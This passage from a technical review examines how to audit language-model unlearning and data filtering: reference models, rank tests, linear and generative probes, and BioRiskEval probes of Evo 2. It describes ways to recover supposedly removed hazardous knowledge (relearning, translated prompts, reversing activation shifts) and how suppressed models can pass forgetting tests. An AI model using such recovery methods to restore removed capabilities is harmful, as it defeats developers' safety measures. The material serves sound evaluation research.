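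### Matching a retrained model

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) also trained models with and without a set of invented facts. They used nine small models from five families, with five seeds each, giving 45 settings and 820 unlearned models. They compared the unlearned models' output probabilities, rather than their hidden states, with those of the retrained model.

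A common test compares the unlearned model with the reference model on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung found that models can pass this test without fully forgetting. Among unlearned models that passed, the loss on forgotten facts in new phrasings was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts a model had never learned. Since loss is negative log-probability, the right answers were about 17 times as likely as they would have been if the model had never learned the facts.

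The models behind this figure made the forgotten answers too likely. Kaleem cites it as the same phenomenon as over-suppression, but Kaleem's own models made the forgotten answers too unlikely. Yang and Yeung did find, as Kaleem did, that gradient ascent and NPO can make forgotten answers much less likely than they are under the retrained model. Researchers therefore need to check for differences in either direction.

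How closely an unlearned model should match its reference depends on how much the reference varies when it is retrained. Yang and Yeung retrained the same reference three times and compared the loss on individual facts between runs. The 90th percentile of the differences was 0.93 nats in the median family and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families. An unlearned model within that distance of the reference is about as close as a second retraining would be.

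Yang and Yeung also tested their reference models against their own pass conditions. One condition was that the loss on retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. The present model, which had learned those facts and had never undergone unlearning, failed it in 41 of 45 settings. The retrained model passed every condition in only one setting. The conditions were too strict for models of this size, which Yang and Yeung could not have seen from the unlearned models alone.

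Their most useful test does not require a retrained model. For each forgotten fact $i$, it compares the unlearned model with the base model that preceded all the invented facts:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{loss}_{\text{unlearned}}(i) - \mathrm{loss}_{\text{base}}(i)$$

The method computes the same difference for invented facts that no model learned, then uses a rank test to check whether the forgotten facts have lower values. If they do, the unlearned model still assigns the forgotten answers a higher probability than it should. The test rejected the present model in all 45 settings and accepted the retrained model in 44.

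The number of never-learned facts matters. With $m$ forgotten and $n$ never-learned facts, the smallest $p$-value the rank test can give is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four unlearned facts and four never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. In some settings, Yang and Yeung tested 20 unlearned models at once, so a model would fail only if its p-value was below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With four facts in each group, no model could have failed, however much it retained. Using 16 never-learned facts lowered the smallest possible p-value to about 0.0002. Adding such facts takes little work because they play no part in training.

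The test can't reliably detect deliberate suppression. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the present model's logits for the forgotten answers, which left its knowledge intact. This model passed the rank test in 28 settings. When they added the comparison with the retrained model and the other output-based checks, it still passed in 12.

### Splitting the information in two

Another approach compares the hidden states of the original and unlearned models directly. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, ask how much information both models share about a label $Y$. With $B$ for the hidden state before unlearning and $U$ for the one afterwards, they write

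$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only }B} + I_{\text{shared}} \qquad\qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only }U} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

They call $I_{\text{only }B}$ the *unlearned* knowledge, because it was in the original model and is gone from the new one. $I_{\text{shared}}$ is the *residual* knowledge.

Two linear probes, one trained on each model's last hidden states, are used to estimate the residual knowledge. Both predict $Y$, with a penalty whenever they disagree about the same text. If the probes can be accurate only by disagreeing, the models share little information about $Y$. The estimate is the entropy of $Y$ minus the average cross-entropy of the two probes.

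The table gives their results, in bits, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. The last column is the sum of the two parts.

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
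| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | | 0.002 | |

The retrained model's value is close to zero, as it should be, so 0.08 looks like a small but real remainder. But the estimates are rough. By the equation above, the sum should equal $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 across methods.

The label $Y$ also limits what the audit can show, because it records only whether a text belongs to the forget set, not what the right answer is. These probes are therefore closer to topic probes than to answer probes.

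RMU has the least residual knowledge here, but Kaleem's RMU model had the largest relearning gain of the methods tested. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Kaleem also found nothing in the RMU model with linear probes. Goel and colleagues found that residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks, at 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families. The measure is therefore somewhat useful for comparing models, even though a low score doesn't rule out relearning.

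Even when researchers know that a deletion took place, whether they can detect it can depend on what they observe. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 classifiers, many with a single example left out. For 7.8% of the examples, they could detect the omission only by examining more dimensions of the hidden states than the output layer uses.

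### When no absent model is available

Researchers can rarely train a reference model that lacks real hazardous knowledge, because they can't identify all the relevant training text and retraining costs too much. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 25% in place of a retrained model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, and acknowledges that a retrained model would probably score at least that high.

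Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, recommend using the best available proxy and stating what it does and doesn't approximate. They suggest three:

- If the model learned the material during fine-tuning, repeat only the fine-tuning without it.
- Retrain a smaller model without the material.
- Use a checkpoint from before the material entered training.

Each reference model has a drawback for a subject like virology. The subject is part of the pretraining data, a smaller model may store it differently, and an early checkpoint also lacks much other knowledge.

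Models trained on filtered data come closest to a model that never learned the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats, and released both kinds. When they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, a model whose knowledge had been suppressed quickly regained its accuracy on the biology questions, but the filtered models did not. Researchers who can choose which model to study can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. For any other model, the filtered models are only a rough reference.

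Never-learned facts can also serve as a reference inside the unlearned model. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, used questions about TOFU's fictitious authors as examples of what a model doesn't know and questions about Harry Potter as examples of what it does. They took each question's hidden state and subtracted the hidden state of the same question without the names. The resulting vectors pointed in more consistent directions for Harry Potter than for TOFU in all ten models tested. Knowledge may not be the only reason, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions can concern several unrelated people.

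This substitute works only if the forgotten facts are as hard to guess as the invented ones. TOFU fails this condition when its fictional authors are the forget set. Yang and Yeung found that a model retrained without those authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about them, because the remaining profiles have a similar style. Its loss on new invented questions was about 8 nats. Their rank test therefore rejected every unlearned model they tried. Many questions about real biology are also partly guessable from general knowledge, so using invented facts as the reference would require too high a loss as evidence of forgetting.

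Researchers can still build two of the three reference models. The original model serves as the present model, and unlearning it with the lower layers frozen produces the suppressed model without retraining. If a probe can't find the answers in the suppressed model, its failure to find them in an unlearned model is weak evidence that they were removed. Researchers can also add invented facts to the forget set, which requires an extra round of fine-tuning but lets them train a true absent model for those facts. Comparing the unlearned model with this absent model tests the unlearning method, though facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

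For the benchmark questions, the accuracy of a model that sees only the answer options is a better floor than 25%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273.

Sometimes no available reference is good enough to support a verdict. Yang and Yeung's procedure allows for this by returning "uncertified" if the never-learned facts are unsuitable or too few, or if no unlearned model comes close enough to the reference. It still returned "uncertified" in 30 of their 45 settings after they adjusted their pass marks for the variation between retraining runs.

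## What a linear probe can miss

A model can hold a fact even if a linear probe reads it no better than in a model that never learned it. Kaleem's NPO and RMU models, for example, passed this test but relearned birth cities faster than a model that had never learned them could learn them. A model may encode a fact in a form that no linear classifier can read, spread it over several tokens, compute it only for prompts other than those probed, or keep it in the weights without writing it to the residual stream.

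### Labels that no line can separate

Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state encode the birth cities of four people:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velda Orrin | 1 | 1 | Lisbon |
| Person 2 | −1 | −1 | Lisbon |
| Person 3 | 1 | −1 | Oslo |
| Person 4 | −1 | 1 | Oslo |

The city is Lisbon when the two coordinates have the same sign and Oslo when their signs differ, so neither coordinate is informative alone. To classify all four people correctly, a linear probe would need $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ to be positive for both people from Lisbon and negative for both from Oslo. The two Lisbon scores add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive, but the two Oslo scores also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative.

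A line could still get three of the four right, but the usual fitting method doesn't find one. Both cities have the same average hidden state, (0, 0), so the cross-entropy is lowest when all the weights are zero and the probe gives each city a probability of 50%. A probe with two hidden units can separate them perfectly by computing

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) = |x_1 + x_2|$$

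which is 2 for Lisbon and 0 for Oslo.

Researchers can check for this by training a small neural network, an MLP probe, next to the linear one. Because the MLP also memorises better, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the two probes' selectivity:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\ell = \mathrm{Sel}^{\mathrm{MLP}}_\ell - \mathrm{Sel}^{\mathrm{linear}}_\ell$$

A positive gap suggests non-linear structure, and a negative one suggests that the extra capacity went into memorising.

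In language models, MLP probes usually add little to linear ones. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which looks for signs of misconceptions in hidden states, compared the two types on 565 examples. The MLP's F1 score was lower in 11 of 12 comparisons and never more than 0.012 higher. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, the MLP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets differ in more than size, but an MLP may need thousands of examples to find non-linear structure, and a probe trained on half of the WMDP biology questions would have only 636.

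An MLP probe can also support a finding that information is gone. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that linear probes recovered very little information about spatial relations from the last layer of CLIP, a model that matches text with images. An MLP probe scored only 0.086, compared with 0.066 for a linear probe, while a linear probe given just the words of the text scored 0.359.

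After unlearning, a higher score from an MLP probe matters only if it widens the gap between the unlearned model and a retrained one. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) found that, on the CIFAR-10 images, using an MLP instead of a linear probe raised the share of forgotten information recovered from a model unlearned by fine-tuning from 90.2% to 93.5%. The retrained model's score also rose, from 83.3% to 86.7%. The gap stayed at about 7 points, so the MLP found no additional trace of the forgotten data.

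*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports some larger effects. In Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens ranked the first letter of a given word among its top ten tokens only 8% of the time, compared with 91% for an MLP probe. The same MLP trained on shuffled labels reached 35%, so most of the improvement was real. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the letter non-linearly, but the comparison did not include an ordinary linear probe, which might also have found the letter.

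### An output layer that ignores a direction

A probe that picks from a list of cities also can't test longer answers. If Orrin was born "in a fishing village north of Lisbon", the model writes this phrase one token at a time. It may not compute "Lisbon" until it has written "north of", so a probe at the end of the question could miss the city even if the model answers correctly.

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed a probe that writes free text. They motivate it with the theorem mentioned in the introduction. For a fact $S$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the hidden state as

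$$h = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

where $r_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given value of the fact, $\zeta$ is noise along $v$ with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. The output layer is $\varepsilon$-insensitive to $v$ if every entry of $W_{\mathrm{out}}v$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some constant $\lambda$.

Suppose Lisbon and Oslo lie a distance $\delta$ apart along $v$. Switching between them changes every logit by $\lambda\delta$, which softmax cancels, plus at most $\varepsilon\delta$, which it may not. The resulting change in the output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\delta^2$. Averaging over random pairs of facts gives a limit on what the output can reveal in a given context $C$:

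$$I(S;\text{output} \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The information in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not involve $\varepsilon$:

$$I(S;h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. With a variance of 1, $\tau^2 = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hidden state contains at least 0.8 nats of information about the fact, while the output contains at most 0.0001 nats. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the output contains no information about what $v$ carries.

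The theorem shows only that such a model is possible, and its assumptions are quite artificial. It assumes that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of the prompt, but in a real transformer the prompt determines the whole hidden state, so there is no independent noise. The lower bound is also zero if the fact has finitely many possible values, as with twelve cities. The basic idea doesn't need the bound, because a model could place twelve cities at well-separated points along a direction that has no effect on the output layer's result.

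A linear probe could still read the cities from that direction. So the theorem explains why output tests and the logit lens at the last layer can miss a fact, but not why a linear probe would.

### Generative probes

A generative probe is a new output layer for one of the model's intermediate layers. Reisizadeh and colleagues start with a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and train it on 80% of the forget questions, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The probe learns to predict each token of the right answer from the hidden state at the preceding token. The researchers then use the probe to generate answers to the other 20%.

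| Test | Original model's output | Unlearned models' output | Generative probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU questions | 26.7 | 15.6 to 18.6 | Above the output for almost all methods |
| MUSE-News, continuing articles | 56.3 | 0.0 to 22.5 | Significant overlap with the real text at several layers |
| MUSE-News questions | 63.7 | 38.7 to 53.4 | Above the output in the last layers |
| WMDP biology, free text | | Near zero for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO | Substantial content recovered |

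The scores measure how closely the text matches the correct answer or the original article, except on WMDP, where another language model graded the answers. On TOFU, the unlearned models' own outputs kept 58% to 70% of the original score, which means much of the knowledge was never hidden. The drop was larger on the article test, where NPO reduced the overlap in the model's own continuations from 56.3 to 0.3.

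On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But in free text, the generative probes recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the others. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that standard linear probes can miss knowledge that remains after RMU. The accuracies come from an earlier paper, so they may not be for exactly the same models that were probed.

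The generative probe is also linear in each hidden state, so its success doesn't show that RMU leaves knowledge in a non-linear form. Unlike Li and colleagues' four-way probe, it uses the question without the four options, takes a hidden state from every token of the answer, and doesn't require the model to choose a letter, a step that RMU may damage.

Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a probe that scores every token has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million. This is 8,000 times as many as a four-way probe has, and the probe is trained on only about 1,000 questions. Testing on held-out questions guards against simple memorisation, but the probe can still learn things from its training questions that help with the held-out ones.

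TOFU makes it easy for a probe to learn answers from its training questions. The forget set used here has 20 questions on each of 20 authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a split by question, not by author, and a random split would put about 16 questions on each author in the training set. If several answers mention that an author writes crime novels, the probe can use that to answer a held-out question about the author's genre. In biology, the probe could learn the style of the right answers and earn partial credit from the grader for plausible text.

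Reisizadeh and colleagues report no generative probe trained on a model that never learned the forget set, and no control with shuffled answers. Nadaf's results show why a shuffled control can matter. MLP probes with an output for every vocabulary token ranked an object's correct colour in their top ten tokens 82% to 88% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled colours scored 88% to 99%. The list of colours is so short that a probe can succeed while ignoring the object.

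Without the missing controls, the size of the leak is unknown. The year recovered in the introduction's example, 2005, is harder to dismiss, because separate probes on three unlearned models all produced it and a probe on a model trained with PARS, the paper's own unlearning method, did not. But that is only one hand-picked question. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable because all the probes were trained on the same questions. But RMU may score higher partly because it does less general damage to the model, which makes it easier for the probe to write plausible biology.

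A generative probe is in effect a relearning test in which only the output layer can change. It needs the same controls as other relearning tests, namely a model that was never taught the facts and a probe trained on unrelated facts. On TOFU, researchers should also put all questions about the same author in either the training set or the test set.

### Facts that appear under other prompts

A probe reads the hidden states for the prompts that researchers choose, but the model may compute the answer only for other prompts. This is why the ELM model's probe scores rose when Jang and colleagues presented the questions differently. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that rephrased and translated questions consistently bring out facts that models had supposedly forgotten. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds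 that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from key words in the prompt. This may explain the effect of rephrasing, since a wording that restores the focus can restore the answer.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, measured how language affects unlearning. They translated TOFU into four languages, fine-tuned models on the facts in one language, and then unlearned those facts in the same language or another. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, scored out of 100 for agreement with the right answer.

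| Learned in | Unlearned in | Asked in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 93 | 3 |
| English | German | German | 11 | 7 |
| English | German | English | 93 | 76 |
| Turkish | English | English | 11 | 1 |
| Turkish | English | Turkish | 99 | 44 |

Even before unlearning, the model could hardly answer questions in English about the facts it had learned in Turkish. A researcher who tested it only in English afterward would conclude that it had forgotten them, unless they noticed that the score was already low. An auditor who doesn't know which language a model learned a fact in should test several.

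Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning left early layers largely intact. They computed the direction in which unlearning had shifted the hidden states, then reversed the shift as the model answered. This recovered about half of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They used the same direction for every question, and a single direction cannot contain the separate answers, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model.

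### Knowledge that stays in the weights

The weights determine a model's response to every possible prompt, whereas a hidden state contains only what the model has computed for one of them. Suppose an MLP adds $m\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a stored vector pointing towards Lisbon and

$$m = \max(0,\; k \cdot h - c)$$

The weights $k$ respond to Orrin's name, with $k \cdot h = 3$, and the threshold $c$ is originally 0, so $m = 3$. If unlearning raises $c$ to 5 for all birthplace lookups, $m$ becomes 0 and the MLP writes nothing about the city. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then read the result of the lookup, although $k$ and $v$ haven't changed. Fine-tuning on other people's birthplaces could lower $c$ again and restore Orrin's.

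Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of change in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used gradient difference and DPO to unlearn well-known concepts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B. Then they restored parts of each model to their original values and scored how closely the logits returned to their old values, with 1 meaning full recovery. Restoring the stored vectors $v$ gave a score below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients $m$ in only the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more.

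Unlearning had therefore mainly changed how the models used their stored vectors. The output layer had barely changed (its cosine similarity with the original was above 0.999), so it had not stopped responding to a direction it once used. But the experiment doesn't prove that the facts survived. A vector pointing towards Lisbon can be used for anyone born there, and the link from Orrin to Lisbon may come from the restored coefficients, which were taken from the original model.

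Experiments that transplant whole hidden states have the same problem. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), feeding the original model's hidden states into an RMU model at layer 6 restored accuracy to its original level, even though two of the edited layers still ran afterwards. The paper includes the caveat that the original model may have supplied the knowledge. The result does show that the later layers still work when they receive normal input.

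*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that RMU-type methods block access to knowledge. One variant trains the model's hidden states on hazardous text towards their original values plus a fixed random vector $c\,u$. If training reached this target exactly, a newly trained linear probe could do as well on the edited layer as before, because a constant shift removes no information. Yet Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. Training probably doesn't reach the target exactly, but the result suggests that the later layers fail on shifted input. Removing the part of each hidden state along a random direction, instead of adding a vector, left accuracy at 50.2%.

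### Retraining on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights. Imagine training many copies of a model, some on data in which Orrin was born in Lisbon and others on data in which she was born in Oslo, and then unlearning her birth city in all of them. If anyone can tell from the weights which copies learned Lisbon, the information is still there. In symbols, removal requires

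$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

where $U(\theta)$ is the unlearned weights and $Y$ is the answer.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use their relearning test instead. The recovery rates above 88% held for dates of historical events, MMLU subjects and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. Making RMU strong enough to ruin general ability did not prevent recovery. On the historical dates, the test still recovered the facts after unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%.

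They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in Li and colleagues' public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so the low probe scores on RMU models were not good evidence that the hazardous knowledge had been removed.

Results differed for facts that a model had learned only in a short fine-tuning run. For random birthdays of invented people, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed most of the birthdays from the model. Experiments with invented facts, including Kaleem's, could make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts from pretraining.

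Retraining can also miss knowledge. If unlearning gave every person a separate threshold $c$, lowering the thresholds for other people would not recover the knowledge about Orrin. Deeb and Roger approximated this case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still stating others. During unlearning, they froze the lower half of the model, which held the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Retraining passed this test, but they expect it could fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network.

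Probes and retraining can therefore give conflicting results. When a shared threshold blocks the lookup, a probe finds nothing, but retraining brings the facts back. When the model looks up each city and then suppresses each one separately in the last layer, a probe can still read the city, but retraining on facts about other people may not restore the answer.

### How reversible unlearning is

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether it damages other abilities and whether brief fine-tuning reverses the forgetting. The ideal is irreversible forgetting without wider damage. The table shows three of their experiments on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, with technical text and code as the forget set. WAGLE is an unlearning method that changes only the most influential weights.

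| Unlearning | Relearning data | Forget accuracy: before, unlearned, relearned | Retain accuracy: before, unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, low learning rate | Forget set | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2, 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, high learning rate | Forget set | 78.9, 0.0, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0, 1.8 |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE, 50 requests | Unrelated text | 78.9, 27.8, 31.5 | 65.5, 51.4, 53.5 |

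At the low learning rate, the forget accuracy is weak evidence of what survived, because relearning on the forget set could have taught the model the same text again. The retain accuracy is better evidence because the retain set was not in the relearning data. Retain accuracy still rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so the model had kept most of that ability in its weights. At the high learning rate, neither score recovered, but the model was useless.

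Xu, Yue and colleagues describe the WAGLE result as "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without catastrophic damage. The hedged wording is important because retain accuracy still dropped by 14 points and the relearning used only unrelated text. In their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, but they did not run this test on the WAGLE model.

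## Checking models trained on filtered data

Developers can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant data before training. They can then use a probe to test whether the model still learned related knowledge from the remaining data.

A model trained on filtered data never held the knowledge, so there is no earlier curve of probe accuracy by layer to compare with. The natural substitute is a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered data, but developers seldom release one. O'Brien and colleagues did so for text, and their released models include checkpoints from partway through training with no filter, a weak filter and a strong filter.

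A probe can also learn from its training labels the knowledge it seems to find in the model. For instance, a probe for real people's birth cities can guess Moscow from a Russian name. A model trained without any biographies could still recognise Russian names from sports results and film credits, and the probe would learn from its labels to link them to Moscow. In an unlearning study, the labels would give the same help to a probe on a reference model trained without the target knowledge, so comparing the unlearned model with the reference model would account for this effect.

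*LUMOS* shows that probes on text models can beat chance on facts the model has never seen. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, linear probes scored 80% to 83% on facts from the training data and 61% to 64% on events that happened after the model's release, where chance is 50%. The later events came from questions that three OLMo 2 models had consistently answered wrongly. Cues in the wording could explain why the probes beat chance on these events. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores for later events were only about 51%.

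### BioRiskEval and Evo 2

The most thorough test of a filtered model with linear probes used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text. It learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on 9 trillion letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). For safety, its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) notes that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

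Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced the BioRiskEval evaluation in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fitted linear regressions at every layer to predict published laboratory measurements from the hidden states, using the kinds of virus that had been filtered out of the model's training data.

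One probe predicted how mutations affect the function of viral proteins. Wei and colleagues trained it on 5,600 mutations, 400 from each of 14 datasets, used another 1,400 to choose the layer, and tested it on 148,505. They scored it by absolute rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the mutations in exactly the right order or exactly the reverse, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The probe scored 0.159, or 0.151 when they chose the layer by training error instead.

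They also scored each mutated sequence by the probability Evo 2 gave it, which requires no labels. On the fuller set of 16 datasets, the average absolute correlation was 0.034. Random scores would average about 0.015 on datasets of these sizes, because taking absolute values makes every chance correlation positive. The model's probabilities therefore contained almost no information about the mutations.

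A second probe predicted the virulence of influenza A strains, measured as their lethality in mice. It was trained on only 37 strains, and at the best layer its predictions for the other 332 had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured values.

As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the same probes on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model not trained on genomes. The probes used the same labels as Evo 2's, and they had the same number of weights because the two models have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same length. Evo 2's best results were 53% and 77% higher than LLaMA's. The scores in the last column are derived from these percentages.

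| Prediction | Evo 2, own probabilities | Evo 2, linear probe | Text model, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | 0.034 | 0.159 | about 0.10 |
| Virulence | | 0.46 | about 0.26 |

### What the text model rules out

The control shows that labels and generic processing of letters account for much of the result, but not all of it. The text model reached about two thirds of Evo 2's score on mutations and more than half of its score on virulence.

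The gap on virulence is probably real. If the 332 strains were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.37 to 0.54 for Evo 2 and 0.16 to 0.36 for the text model. But many influenza strains are closely related, and both models' scores come from the layer that did best on the test set, which inflates them. A different sample of 37 training strains could also change the results.

Wei and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that Evo 2 likely acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers, says such knowledge "may persist" in the hidden layers. The control doesn't establish that Evo 2 has this knowledge, because Evo 2 differs from the text model in everything it learned about DNA, most of which is unrelated to the excluded viruses.

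The mathematics of the virulence probe shows how general features could be enough. With 4,096 weights and 37 training strains, infinitely many probes fit the training data perfectly. The usual closed-form solutions choose weights that are a combination of the training strains' hidden states $h_i$. Leaving out the offset, the prediction for a new strain with hidden state $h$ is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{37} c_i\,(h_i \cdot h)$$

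where the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the training labels. The probe predicts high virulence for a strain whose hidden state resembles those of training strains with high virulence. This can work if the model merely gives related genomes similar hidden states, since the labels supply the information about virulence. A model that has learned how DNA is organised would plausibly do this better than a text model, even if it had learned nothing about influenza.

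The mutation probe has a similar weakness because the same proteins appear in its training and test sets. This is like training a birth-city probe on some of Velda Orrin's prompts and testing it on the rest. The probe can learn from the training labels which parts of a protein tolerate change, then apply this to other mutations in the same parts. Holding out whole proteins would be a stricter test.

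Another result suggests that the virulence probe doesn't depend much on knowledge of viral sequences. A version of Evo 2 with extra training on influenza genomes predicted those genomes far better, but its best virulence correlation was only about 5% higher. With so few labels, though, the probe may not have been able to use what the model had learned.

### Simpler baselines

A baseline that uses no model would help separate these explanations. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) compares a classifier that uses the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter Evo 2 with one that uses only counts of each possible six-letter sequence in a stretch of DNA. The classifier using counts did better on 52 of 57 classification tasks, and adding the hidden states to the counts improved the results on only 8.

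DNA has four letters, so there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ such counts, as many as the coordinates in the hidden states that Wei and colleagues probed, and the same regression could run on either. If the counts predicted virulence as well as Evo 2 does, the 0.46 would not be evidence of hidden viral knowledge. The counts might do worse here, because Civale and colleagues used a smaller model, read only its last layer and mostly tested tasks such as finding the regions that control genes. NTv3, another model they tested, did worse than the counts on only 13 tasks.

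Civale and colleagues also shuffled sequences in a way that preserves every six-letter count. A probe that relies only on those counts should do equally well on shuffled sequences. Probes on NTv3 did worse, even after retraining, so they were using information about letter order. Civale and colleagues report no shuffling results for Evo 2.

The more labels a probe is trained on, the more of the task it can learn from them. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the frozen hidden states of 66 models, using a collection of 58,314 viral sequences. The 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 scored 81.3 out of 100 at predicting what kind of host a virus infects and 58.5 at placing it in the virus family tree. A small network trained only on the labelled sequences scored 84.4 and 66.1. With that many labels, a high score is weak evidence of what the filtered model already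 knew.

BioRiskEval is stronger in this respect, because a useful prediction from 37 strains requires hidden states that already organise the sequences well. Probes scored much lower with few labels in *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026). The average score across 40 genome models fell from 0.488 with all the labels to 0.253 in a ten-example setting and 0.106 with one example, on a scale where guessing gives 0. On virus tasks, the score with one example was 0.027.

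Filtered data can also contain traces of the excluded subject. AIDO.DNA-7B, which was trained on no viral sequences, scored 69.9 on the family-tree task, well above Evo 2. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned from viral DNA embedded in the genomes of host species, but they did not test this.

### Models with and without the filter

To find out what a filter removed, researchers need the same model trained without it. No such version of Evo 2 exists, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matching pairs of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They measured mutation effects with the models' own probabilities.

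In the largest pair, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation on viral datasets by 0.124 and left other proteins almost unaffected. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 for influenza's family.

BioRiskEval's virulence data and half of its 14 mutation datasets concern influenza. If Evo 2 behaves like the protein models, an unfiltered version might score about the same on influenza as the filtered one. The probe's success on influenza would then be weak evidence that the filter had failed.

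Maiwald and colleagues also used a linear probe to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other, based on the model's attention weights. Filtering had a small effect in the largest pair of models, lowering the probe's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raising it by 0.6 points on others. Each model had only one training run, so the differences between model sizes are uncertain.

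Wei and colleagues compare Evo 2 with ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters whose training data included viruses. They note that the Evo 2 mutation probe's score of 0.159 is similar to ESM-2's. But Evo 2's probe used 5,600 labels, while ESM-2's score came from its own probabilities and used none. Probing both models would be a fairer comparison.

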